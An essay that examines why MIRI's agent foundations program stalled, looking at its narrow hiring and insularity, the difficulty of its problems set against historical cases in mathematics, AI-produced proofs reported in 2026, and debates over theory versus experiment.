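A stranger could apply for an engineering job, but that didn't always lead anywhere. The applicant who wrote *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* took a multiple-choice test, after which MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did. This is only one case, and later that year MIRI gave up on the program it had been hiring engineers for.

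Hiring people you know does save time. Alex Altair, who runs a small agent foundations group, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that vetting a "random person from the internet" is much harder than messaging someone he already knows.

### How strong were they on paper?

MIRI's theorists have a reputation for being extraordinarily gifted. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser asked for recruits with mathematical skill "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", referring to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. They also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and too committed to reducing the risk from AI to leave for a hedge fund.

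Readers doubted that contests were the right measure. One reader, a gold medalist, had hardly used mathematics since university. Another suggested looking at original research instead. A third replied that most young people haven't had a chance to do any, and that supervisors often plan the research of those who have.

The table shows what MIRI published about its theorists in *Final fundraiser day* (2015), a 2017 announcement, and *Our Team*.

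| Researcher | Joined | Education | Other background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein | 2014 | Bachelor's in mathematics, Vienna | None given |
| LaVictoire | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics, Berkeley | Machine learning in industry |
| Taylor | 2015 | Master's in computer science, Stanford | Part-time work with MIRI |
| Critch | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics, Berkeley | Stock trading by algorithm; co-founder of CFAR and SPARC |
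| Garrabrant | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics, UCLA | Research on counting problems |
| Eisenstat | 2017 | Pure mathematics, Waterloo | Research in logic; deep learning at Google |
| Herreshoff | 2017 | Bachelor's in mathematics, Stanford | Two honorable mentions in the Putnam, a university contest; five years at Google |
| Benson-Tilsen | 2017 | Bachelor's in mathematics, Chicago; on leave from a doctorate in logic at Berkeley | Co-author of *Logical Induction* |
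| Demski | 2017 | Working on a doctorate in computer science, Southern California | Research on general AI |

Three of the nine had doctorates in mathematics, and two more had started doctorates. Only Herreshoff has a contest result listed, an honorable mention in the Putnam, which is below the top places. Mihály Bárász, the lead author of the FairBot paper, had the best result, a perfect score at the Olympiad. MIRI announced him as a new researcher in 2015, but he postponed his start and still hadn't joined by March 2017. Christiano, a silver medalist, worked with MIRI as an outside associate. James Payor had a silver medal from the equivalent contest in programming. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced his arrival, but he came when MIRI was mostly hiring for its private research.

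These are the credentials one would expect of students and recent graduates at a good mathematics department, though MIRI's short biographies may have left out medals that some of the others won. The case that some of these people were much more talented than their credentials suggest rests on their later work, especially logical induction, and on the opinions of people who knew them.

The summer program doesn't seem to have been extremely selective either. It had 50 applicants for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, according to MIRI (2018). So it admitted 40% of applicants the first year and about 18% the next, though MIRI later hired only a few of the people it admitted.

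### Who was missing?

None of the nine had been a professor or run an established research group. MIRI's listed research staff included no senior mathematicians or academic philosophers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, advised MIRI, but occasional advice doesn't replace supervision from someone who reads every draft.

MIRI's leaders knew they needed senior people. In 2012 Muehlhauser planned to consult department heads and experienced research leaders about how to run a technical team. In *Mathematicians and mathletes*, he asked successful academic mathematicians and contest winners to help with the institute's strategy. He wanted the senior people's advice, but he aimed his recruiting at the young.

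He preferred young people partly because he thought mathematicians get worse at inventing new mathematics as they age. A reader replied with a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton. In the studies it covered, mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of that peak, but the average quality of each contribution didn't change with age. The reader then recalled newer studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. Whichever results are right, an older mathematician could still have been very useful to MIRI, and would also have known how to supervise.

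Another reader worried about the shortage of philosophers, because MIRI seemed to want one person like Yudkowsky and a team of mathematicians. The reader asked who would catch that person's mistakes, and thought MIRI shouldn't build the team if it couldn't find a second person like him. Several of the 2014 problems partly involved working out what the right question was, so skill in proving theorems could not be enough to solve them.

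In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors had already pointed to the lack of supervision. This seems to be the effect of narrow hiring most likely to have held back MIRI's research. It would have been fairly easy to fix, since one experienced mathematician could have guided all four theorists.

### How a closed circle could do harm

Requiring candidates to share your concerns makes the pool much smaller. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5,000 mathematicians are good enough to do this work and one in a hundred is committed to reducing the risk from AI. If commitment has nothing to do with ability, a group that hires only the committed has 50 people to choose from, and a 90% chance of missing all ten of the best mathematicians. Muehlhauser thought the number of people who met all his criteria might be close to zero, so he planned to look for mathematical ability first and then teach people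 about AI risk. The requirement would also do less harm if LessWrong attracted unusually able people, as it may have.

A test of commitment can also keep out useful critics. The reader who asked about philosophers thought a very rational person would probably want to work on AI risk but remain quite unsure about it. Such a person might not seem committed enough, but would be well suited to question the assumptions everyone else shared.

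MIRI's theorists also wrote mostly for people they knew. MIRI's list of its public research for 2018 has more than 30 items, most of them forum posts. The theorists used terms such as "tiling", "Vingean reflection" and "Löbian obstacle" that a logician or economist wouldn't recognize, even when the underlying question was familiar. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, they gave three main answers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

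Errors can last when work has few readers. Nobody repaired the flaws in the 2016 grain of truth paper until 2025. But that paper had appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, so publishing in academic venues doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught either. The work seems to have needed more people who cared enough to build on it and would find the gaps as they did.

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor wrote that people around the two organizations believed they had a special role in saving the world, partly because they were "actually trying" and others weren't. She thought such beliefs make a group more insular, stop it from learning from outsiders, give a few special people too much influence, and push everyone to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their ability. As far as she knew, nobody at MIRI had thought Kant worth reading for their research.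 Much of her social life was within the community, and a lot of it consisted of "debugging", in which people tried to fix one another's habits of thought.

Taylor also wrote that she had a psychotic episode in October 2017, which she connected partly with this atmosphere, and that several others in the same social circle had breakdowns. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed a different group she belonged to, though he said he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. She answered him in *Occupational Infohazards*. Outsiders can't settle what caused her illness, but her account of how the group at MIRI learned, or failed to learn, doesn't depend on the cause.

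Kosoy makes some of the same criticisms without the personal history. She was a MIRI research associate for years and has great respect for many of its people. But she thinks MIRI was an echo chamber, deferred too much to its founder's ideas, was badly organized and, out of hubris, paid too little attention to earlier research. She waited to say so until MIRI was no longer paying her. MIRI had never pressed her to keep quiet, but she found it unnerving to criticize the people who paid her. Any small field has this problem when one organization pays most of the people qualified to criticize it.

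### What MIRI's defenders can say

MIRI collaborated with outside researchers, including Ramana Kumar, who built the self-trusting theorem prover with Fallenstein, and Jan Leike, the first author of the grain of truth paper. Armstrong, a research associate, had an Oxford doctorate in mathematics. In 2018 MIRI's interns held a workshop with interns from Russell's research center at Berkeley, and MIRI's researchers presented logical induction to economists. That year, an intern, three outside collaborators and Garrabrant also worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. It became one of the best-known papers in AI safety.

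That paper is good evidence that newcomers could contribute quickly, which is what we would expect if narrow hiring was holding MIRI back. But most of them had come through the usual routes, so the paper also shows that those routes could produce good people.

It would also have been hard to do this research anywhere else. Krueger says most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. A young mathematician who wanted to spend two years on what a good reasoner should believe about unproved theorems would have struggled to find a department willing to pay for it. Taylor doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university. She says she did some of her best research there and made many of her current friends through the community.

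Others who had worked at MIRI or CFAR disputed Taylor's account. Soares called her contributions valuable but thought she had misunderstood him. For example, when he talked about what "we" needed to do to make AI safe, he meant humanity, and he thinks she may have taken him to mean MIRI. Someone who had worked for both organizations hadn't much enjoyed either job, but only because of ordinary workplace problems that Taylor hadn't mentioned. When an anonymous commenter described CFAR's staff as alienated from the rest of society, another former employee replied that their own outside friendships had grown stronger in those years.

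Salamon, however, agreed with much of what Taylor wrote. She said that as a leader of CFAR she had often been defensive and had withheld information to keep control. People in the same small community evidently had very different experiences of it, perhaps because so much depended on whom they spent time with.

### Bad recruiting or bad philosophy?

MIRI began with a philosophy in which a few formal ideas, including Bayesian probability, expected utility maximization, and Solomonoff's ideal predictor, capture most of good reasoning. Its 2014 agenda listed places where this picture was incomplete. After the agent foundations team closed, Taylor suggested two ways to understand the failure. The philosophy may have been mostly right, and the strategy of recruiting people with strong technical minds to complete it failed. Or the philosophy may have been mostly wrong, and somebody needs to start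 from a different one.

She noticed that hardly anyone acted as though the first reading were true. The main exception she gave was Orthogonal, another small agent foundations organization. She also considered the more general possibility that no single system can cover all of good reasoning, because people always need judgment about when to apply a system and when to set it aside.

A reader replied that people have been trying to explain thought mathematically since at least Alan Turing's work on computation, and that one institute's failure to finish in about ten years is weak evidence that it can't be done. That seems right, especially since so few people worked on it.

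If MIRI's recruiting held the research back, people from other backgrounds who start from roughly the same ideas should get further than MIRI did. If the philosophy was the problem, they should get stuck in the same places, and progress should come from people who start from different ideas.

Kosoy thinks MIRI's failure has made this question harder to answer. She considers the broad aims of agent foundations essential to any serious attempt at alignment. But MIRI was the field's pioneer, and when it gave up, many people concluded that anything similar was bound to fail. People who believed its extreme pessimism also saw little point in trying. She proposes a separate community, made up mostly of people with at least a PhD graduate's knowledge, with its own conferences, university groups and perhaps journals.

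Nobody has measured how many people MIRI discouraged, but the effect didn't stop Resolution from winning a large grant and starting its new team.

### Did outsiders get further?

Several groups outside MIRI have worked on its questions or close relatives of them.

| Question | Outside work | Further than MIRI? | Connection with MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How players can learn to predict each other | Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, a full solution with a shared oracle | Leike and Taylor helped |
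| Which programs cooperate after reading each other's code | Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, on one open question | Critch, once at MIRI, had helped to pose it |
| What a capable agent must know about its world | Richens, Everitt and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, but only for agents separate from their world | None of them on MIRI's staff |
| Whether two minds must share concepts | Wentworth and Lorell | Yes, under certain conditions | Same online community |
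| How to estimate facts nobody has proved | Alignment Research Center | Closer to practical use, but less general | Its founder had been a MIRI associate |
| What would follow from an action the agent won't take | Academic decision theorists | No | Mostly separate |

The third result extends the causal-model theorem that Richens and Everitt had proved at Google DeepMind. With two colleagues, they showed in 2025 that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals, each taking many steps, must have learned a model of its surroundings. MIRI had no comparable result. But their agent, like Alexei with his video game, acts on a world that doesn't contain it, so they made progress partly by leaving out the difficulty that MIRI considered central.

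The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, works on a problem closely related to logical uncertainty. Its researchers want quick estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. In 2025 they were trying to estimate a neural network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, for the same amount of computing. That is far closer to something an engineer could use than logical induction is. But they had no general method, and they weren't trying to give sensible probabilities to every mathematical statement, as Garrabrant and his colleagues had been.

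Academic decision theorists are the best comparison, because they are numerous, well trained and mostly independent of MIRI. They have found strong objections to functional decision theory, but they haven't filled the gap its inventors admitted. The theory relies on what would happen if the agent chose differently, and MIRI wanted to explain how to determine that when the agent is a known program. Few philosophers have tried to do this. Most assume that the question already makes sense and argue about how to use the answer.

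Outsiders have gone further on several narrow questions. This suggests MIRI would have gained something from a wider range of colleagues. It also gives Taylor's first reading some support, since most of these outsiders use probability and expected utility much as MIRI did. But nobody has solved the five-and-ten problem in general, or shown how an agent can trust a smarter successor with a different design. If the habits of one small community had been the main obstacle, someone with different habits should have had a good chance of solving one of these problems by now.

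The comparison would be more convincing if the outsiders had fewer ties to MIRI and had worked on its hardest problems for longer. Half the groups in the table either have members or founders who had worked with MIRI or answered a question posed by one of its former researchers. Resolution's new team won't improve the comparison much yet, because four of its first five theorists had worked at MIRI or with Soares. Resolution plans to hire more experienced researchers, which could provide a better test if it hires them from mathematics and philosophy departments.

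## Were the problems simply too hard?

People outside MIRI got stuck on its main problems too, so perhaps those problems are just very hard. But problems can be hard for different reasons. With Fermat's last theorem, people knew what they had to prove but not how to prove it. Other problems are hard because nobody has found the right definition, and a few turn out to have no solution of the kind people wanted. What we can learn from MIRI's roughly 40 researcher-years depends on which kind of problem it faced.

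### Clear questions without proofs

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles finished a proof in 1994, after about eight years of work and with Richard Taylor's help on the last step. Wiles was able to start only because other mathematicians had just shown that the theorem would follow from a 1950s conjecture about elliptic curves. A mathematician in 1700 didn't have these ideas and couldn't have made up for them by working harder.

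Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. He said he had looked briefly for a proof and put the search aside because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. Mathematicians have been looking for a proof for the 167 years since.

P versus NP, which Stephen Cook framed in 1971, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a much faster way to find one than trying every group. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026.

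The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 person-years have gone into P versus NP so far. The figure is a rough estimate by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, but even if it is several times too high, MIRI's effort was tiny by comparison. If the work on P versus NP had been spread evenly over 55 years, it would have passed MIRI's total within the first year, when nobody could have learned much from a failure to solve the problem.

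The best evidence that P versus NP is hard comes from theorems showing that whole families of methods can't settle it. These theorems explain why people are stuck, which the problem's age by itself doesn't. In 1975 three researchers considered programs that can consult an oracle that instantly answers one kind of question. They showed that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. So no argument that works equally well whatever the oracle can settle the question, and that ruled out most of the methods people had at the time. Researchers have since ruled out two more broad families of methods.

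### Definitions that a few people found

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether a statement follows from given axioms. To prove that none exists, someone first had to define "mechanical procedure". Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post each published a definition in 1936, and the three turned out to be equivalent. Counting Kurt Gödel, Jacques Herbrand and two of Church's students, about seven people did the main work. Even if all seven had worked on nothing else from 1928 to 1936, the total would be 56 researcher-years, and the real figure was much lower.

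Gödel didn't find Church's definition of computability convincing, but he accepted Turing's, which starts from what a person can do with pencil and paper. People have to be convinced that a definition captures the right idea, and a proof alone can't convince them.

Claude Shannon published his measure of information in 1948, after working on the subject part-time for about eight years. He wanted a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and gives the same total when a choice happens in stages. Apart from the unit, only one formula does all this:

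H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss carries 1 bit of information, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time carries about 0.47 bits.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did something similar for choice in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few simple conditions acts as if they were maximizing the expected value of a quantity called utility. Andrei Kolmogorov published his axioms for probability in a short book in 1933.

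These successes look quick partly because of where we start counting. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat calculated the odds in games of chance in 1654, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed a form of expected utility in 1738. For agent foundations, we could start counting from MIRI's first workshop in 2012 or from the first published discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. On either count, the field is younger than probability theory was when Kolmogorov wrote down its axioms.

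Finding a good definition can also take decades of trial and error. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence of coin tosses is random if no rule for picking out some of the tosses changes the proportion of heads. Twenty years later Jean Ville showed that a gambler can still win by betting on some sequences that pass such tests. Per Martin-Löf found a better definition in 1966. In 1971 Claus Schnorr showed that Martin-Löf's definition is equivalent to saying that no betting strategy of a certain computable kind can win without limit. MIRI's criterion for logical induction is closely related to that idea.

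### Programs that ran into a theorem

In the early 1920s Hilbert set out to prove that mathematics contains no contradictions, using only simple reasoning about finite objects. About ten people worked on this before Gödel's theorems of 1931 showed that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency. Most logicians concluded that Hilbert's simpler methods couldn't prove it either. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, but he needed a principle that can't be justified within arithmetic.

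Rudolf Carnap worked from the 1940s until his death in 1970 on a logic that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. One result was a formula for predicting, say, the color of the next ball from an urn. If m of the n balls drawn so far were red, and there are k possible colors, the probability that the next is red is

(m + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The number λ sets how slowly a person learns from evidence. Suppose there are two colors and eight of the first ten balls were red. The probability that the next ball is red is 80% with λ = 0, 75% with λ = 2, and 65% with λ = 10. Carnap wanted logic to determine this probability, but his logic didn't determine the right λ. In 1963 Hilary Putnam added that no computable method can learn every computable pattern, because someone can always construct a computable sequence that does the opposite of what the method predicts.

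The continuum hypothesis is an example of a precise question that current axioms can't answer. Georg Cantor proposed in 1878 that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that the standard axioms can't refute this, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it either. Set theorists still disagree about whether to look for new axioms that would settle it.

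| Case | First raised | Decisive work | People, roughly | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's last theorem | 1637 | 1986–1994 | Hundreds | Proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 2026 | Hundreds, then one with an AI system | Proof |
| P versus NP | 1971 | None yet | 3,000–6,000 person-years | Open |
| Computability | 1928 | 1934–1936 | 7 | Agreed definition |
| Probability | 1654 | 1900–1933 | 10 | Agreed axioms |
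| Information | 1924 | 1940–1948 | 3 or 4 | Agreed definition |
| Expected utility | 1738 | 1940–1947 | 4 | Standard theory |
| Random sequences | 1919 | 1939–1971 | 6 | Widely used definition |
| Hilbert's program | About 1921 | 1931 | 10 | Impossible as planned |
| Carnap's inductive logic | 1940s | None | 10 | Stalled |
| Continuum hypothesis | 1878 | 1938–1963 | Dozens | Standard axioms can't settle it |

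This table is a poor guide to the odds of success because it lists only cases that people remember. Open problems become famous because nobody can solve them quickly. Students learn Shannon's definition because it worked, and they learn about Hilbert's program because the proof that it couldn't work was a great discovery. Most attempts to define something important were probably forgotten. In the table, five searches for a definition or a set of axioms succeeded and three programs fell short of their goal, which suggests a success rate of 63%. If another 72 such attempts failed and were forgotten, the rate would be about 6%, but nobody knows the real number. The successes show that a few people can sometimes do this, but they don't give any particular group reason to expect that it will succeed.

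### Where MIRI's problems belong

The Löbian obstacle is most like Hilbert's program. In both cases, people wanted to use a formal system to prove that reasoning as strong as its own is trustworthy, and a theorem prevents it. Fallenstein and Kumar's remedy for their theorem prover resembles Gentzen's, since both rely on assuming something stronger. The theorem explains most of the slow progress here, because more researchers, or more talented ones, would have run into it too.

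But the theorem applies only to the researchers' original goal, and sometimes they can aim for a slightly weaker one. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent system of arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász used probabilities to get around this. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, their system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The system can therefore describe its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, though never exactly. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo says a logic professor told him that the result belongs in every logic textbook. A similar compromise might allow agents to trust their successors, and logical inductors' trust in their own later beliefs is a step in that direction.

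Other questions on MIRI's list were ordinary mathematics. The grain of truth problem took 32 years to solve, even for players who share an oracle, but few people were working on it. The question of what happens when FairBot plays against its mirror image was open for only four years. Neither question seems comparable in difficulty to Fermat's last theorem.

Logical uncertainty was a problem of definition, and Garrabrant and a few others solved a large part of it once they found the right requirement. Something similar happened with computability. But their criterion allows any prices on a given day, just as Carnap's formula allowed any λ, so two reasoners can both satisfy it and disagree completely about a question they have to answer tomorrow.

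Human values can't be learned from behavior alone, because behavior doesn't determine what an agent wants. Similarly, the standard axioms of set theory don't settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the possible sizes of infinite sets. In both cases, researchers have to add assumptions and then argue about which ones are true.

This leaves three of the most important problems: what would follow from an action the agent won't take, what makes an agent corrigible, and what "diamond" refers to when the agent adopts a new model of physics. All three need definitions that nobody has found. They could be like computability in 1930, which was defined within a decade, or like inductive logic in 1950, which still has no agreed definition. Researchers in both fields had good examples, partial results and gifted colleagues, but couldn't have told from these whether they would succeed.

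MIRI spent about seven researcher-years on each of about half a dozen problems. That is a small effort compared with what went into the successful definitions in the table, and one large partial success in half a dozen attempts is a respectable result. The record gives good reason to think that the proof-based version of trust was too hard, but much less reason to think so about the three problems that still need a definition.

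### The famous problems of 2026

Within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known problems in mathematics and computer science. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). On October 6, it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as any problem in NP. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system.

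Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, which settles an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of larger grids, but the new proofs show that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications computes the permanent nearly as fast. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that computer scientists had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

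A problem's age was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. The Unique Games Conjecture was 24 years old, VP versus VNP was 47, and the Riemann hypothesis was 167. P versus NP is 55 years old and still open.

Expert forecasts were not much better. Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, published his forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026, nine months before the conjecture was resolved, he thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week before that proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035, though he notes that many of them rarely update their predictions.

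Specialists also misjudged the relative difficulty of problems. On November 24 OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows like n to the power 9/4. Many experts had been confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP are different. He had followed the question for decades and was still that wrong, so nobody's sense of how hard the five-and-ten problem is deserves much confidence.

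The proofs would be weaker evidence about difficulty in general if AI companies had been choosing famous problems that suited their systems. Yudkowsky says it was fair to suspect this until November, but that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as the test for about thirty years.

Some of the problems were also closer to a solution than their age suggested. Hours before OpenAI's announcement about Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress he had made with Alpöge, building on a program that two other mathematicians had started. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own as rumors of an AI proof spread. Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier version of the problem, combined with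 an astounding amount of other number theory, so much of what the proof needed already existed. A problem's age doesn't show whether it needs one great idea or only somebody to put together a very large number of known ones.

Fortnow still doesn't expect anyone, human or machine, to settle P versus NP in his lifetime. He thinks a proof that P and NP differ would have to show that every possible fast method fails, and he thinks nobody has a good approach to this. A reader replied that people could once have said the same of Johannes Kepler's claim about the densest way to stack spheres, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that Kepler's contemporaries didn't have. The reader has a good point, and Fortnow's argument does sound like what people say before a breakthrough. But he can also point to three families of methods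 that provably won't work.

### Why the proofs say less about agent foundations

Everyone agreed on what would count as a solution to these problems, which gave AI systems an advantage they wouldn't have with most of MIRI's. The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, even though it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read in that time. It could do this because Lean's main library already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

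Nobody can write such a file for corrigibility. A computer could confirm that an agent meets some definition of corrigibility, but not that the definition is the one people need. Gasarch worries about a small version of this problem in ordinary mathematics, where someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly and end up with a valid proof of something else. In agent foundations, most of the work is choosing what to translate. Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), says the researchers now in the same position are those who cared about "crisply-stated problems", but few of MIRI's problems were that crisp.

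The proofs did require new concepts, though. One of OpenAI's October results is that five colors aren't enough to paint every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one inch apart match. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), Gasarch explains that the AI defined a new kind of well-behaved coloring, proved that any coloring with five colors would lead to one of these, and then proved that no such coloring exists. When he heard the result, he assumed that a computer had found a bigger network than the 1,581-point one Aubrey de Grey used in 2018 to show that four colors aren't enough. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on Unique Games for years, said its proof uses a "completely new bizarre code".

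So AI can invent useful definitions, at least when it has a theorem to aim at. The new kind of coloring was a good idea because it finished the proof. Someone trying to define what "would happen" if an agent acted differently has no such theorem to aim at. The 2026 results are a strong reason to expect answers to the precise questions MIRI left behind, such as how long FairBot's proofs have to be, but they are little evidence about the questions that still need a definition.

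### A messy subject, or one nobody understands yet?

A search for definitions can succeed only if there is something fairly simple to define. Readers argued about this in the comments on *What just happened?*, Ngo's 2026 retrospective on AI alignment. Ngo has a stake in the question because he now works on agent foundations, but he was fairly dismissive of the field for his first five years in AI safety.

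The reader who thought intelligence too complicated for a physics-like theory also expected any such theory to depend on absurd simplifications, and thought that even studying human intelligence more closely would be more relevant. Someone replied by asking whether physics wouldn't have looked too complicated before Newton, life before Darwin, and mathematical thought before Turing. A subject that is really messy and a subject that nobody understands look much the same to the people studying them. The person replying thought that assuming real messiness had been a terrible bet in many fields, though not all.

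That list has the same fault as the table of definitions, because it includes only subjects that turned out to have simple theories. Physiologists have studied the human body for centuries without finding an equivalent of Newton's laws, and few expect to. But the reply does show that when a subject looks messy, that is weak evidence that it has no simple theory.

Another skeptic, in a separate debate about whether all minds share certain natural concepts, pointed out that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy. People had lived without them for some 200,000 years. This is a good argument against assuming that every intelligent mind will arrive at the same concepts. It also shows that a simple and powerful concept can go unnoticed for almost all of human history, which should encourage people looking for one.

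The best argument for messiness is that evolution and AI training both tend to favor shortcuts, because working out the best action from first principles takes a great deal of computation. People seem to run largely on habits and impulses that depend on their circumstances, and a theory of ideal choice may describe them badly. But a theory of ideals, such as logical induction, can still be useful. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest efficiency any heat engine could have, and his limit applies to every real engine, however clumsy its design.

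I think a compact theory of ideal reasoning probably exists, because researchers have already found substantial parts of it. A compact theory that predicts what real agents will want and do is much more doubtful, though it is closer to what engineers would need to trust a machine.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests that safety may not require such a theory. It says that alignment as a whole is comparable in difficulty to P versus NP only if most current safety work will be useless for controlling superintelligent AI and success also depends on an abstract advance that few people are working on, which might come from agent foundations. The author finds this a little implausible, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and fixing faults one by one, but accepts that there may be a missing science, as aerodynamics once was for air safety.

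The history of computability suggests that if there were a simple theory of agents to find, separate attempts to find it would converge. Church started with a notation for functions, Turing with a clerk following instructions, and Post with a worker marking boxes. All three arrived at the same set of computable functions, which persuaded people that they had found something real. Agent foundations now has functional decision theory, infra-Bayesianism, Cartesian frames and several other ways to describe an agent, and nobody has shown that they all describe the same thing.

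## Did the work stall for want of experiments?

Physicists with several rival descriptions of the same thing would look for an experiment that could decide between them. MIRI's theorists rarely had such an experiment, and for most of the program's history they had only proofs. A proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but understanding real agents also requires experiments to test whether a theory fits the world.

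Anyone can check the proof of Löb's theorem, but whether the theorem makes it hard for real agents to trust their successors depends on how real agents reason, and more logic won't settle that. A lack of experiments could explain why MIRI kept proving theorems while arguments about definitions dragged on, but it could also be that good definitions are harder to find than proofs.

### A science without a laboratory

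Alex Altair explains in *Agent foundations* why he runs no experiments. He thinks agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so he doesn't need to examine any particular agent. Chemists need a lot of data because everyday experience fits too many theories of matter. But Altair believes that decades of living among people and years of talking to other researchers have already given him the facts he needs about agents. He still needs to understand those facts. He also sees little use in testing today's AI models, because he doesn't think they show the phenomenon he is trying to understand.

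Altair's favorite comparison is with the theory of computation. Archimedes couldn't have worked it out, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine, but Altair thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have, long before anyone invented the transistor. He also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation to build better computers, but readers pointed out that Turing was answering Hilbert's question about mechanical procedures. This weakens the comparison, because someone trying to define corrigibility has no such question to answer.

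The long reply to Altair came from a critic who doesn't work in AI safety. The critic accepts that fairly simple mathematics describes the physical world very well, but points out that infinitely many equally simple sets of rules describe nothing. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, so they overestimate how far elegance can guide them. Computation may also be unusual among everyday ideas in having such a neat definition.

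The critic then asks why Altair ignores the agents already available to him. People are intelligent and pursue goals some of the time, and AI models are cheap to experiment on. If a theory applies to neither, there is little reason to trust it when applied to a superintelligence. The critic wants a theory of agency to explain which parts of human behavior look like the pursuit of goals and which don't, and thinks this requires new data.

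Another reader defended theory by listing ideas that began with hard thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines. The critic replied that scientists later tested such ideas against observations and threw out the ones that failed.

Altair's answer narrowed the disagreement. He had used "experiments" to mean things like training a neural network, and he says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more. That is reasonable for one researcher, but it gives him the least outside correction while he is choosing his definitions, when he needs it most.

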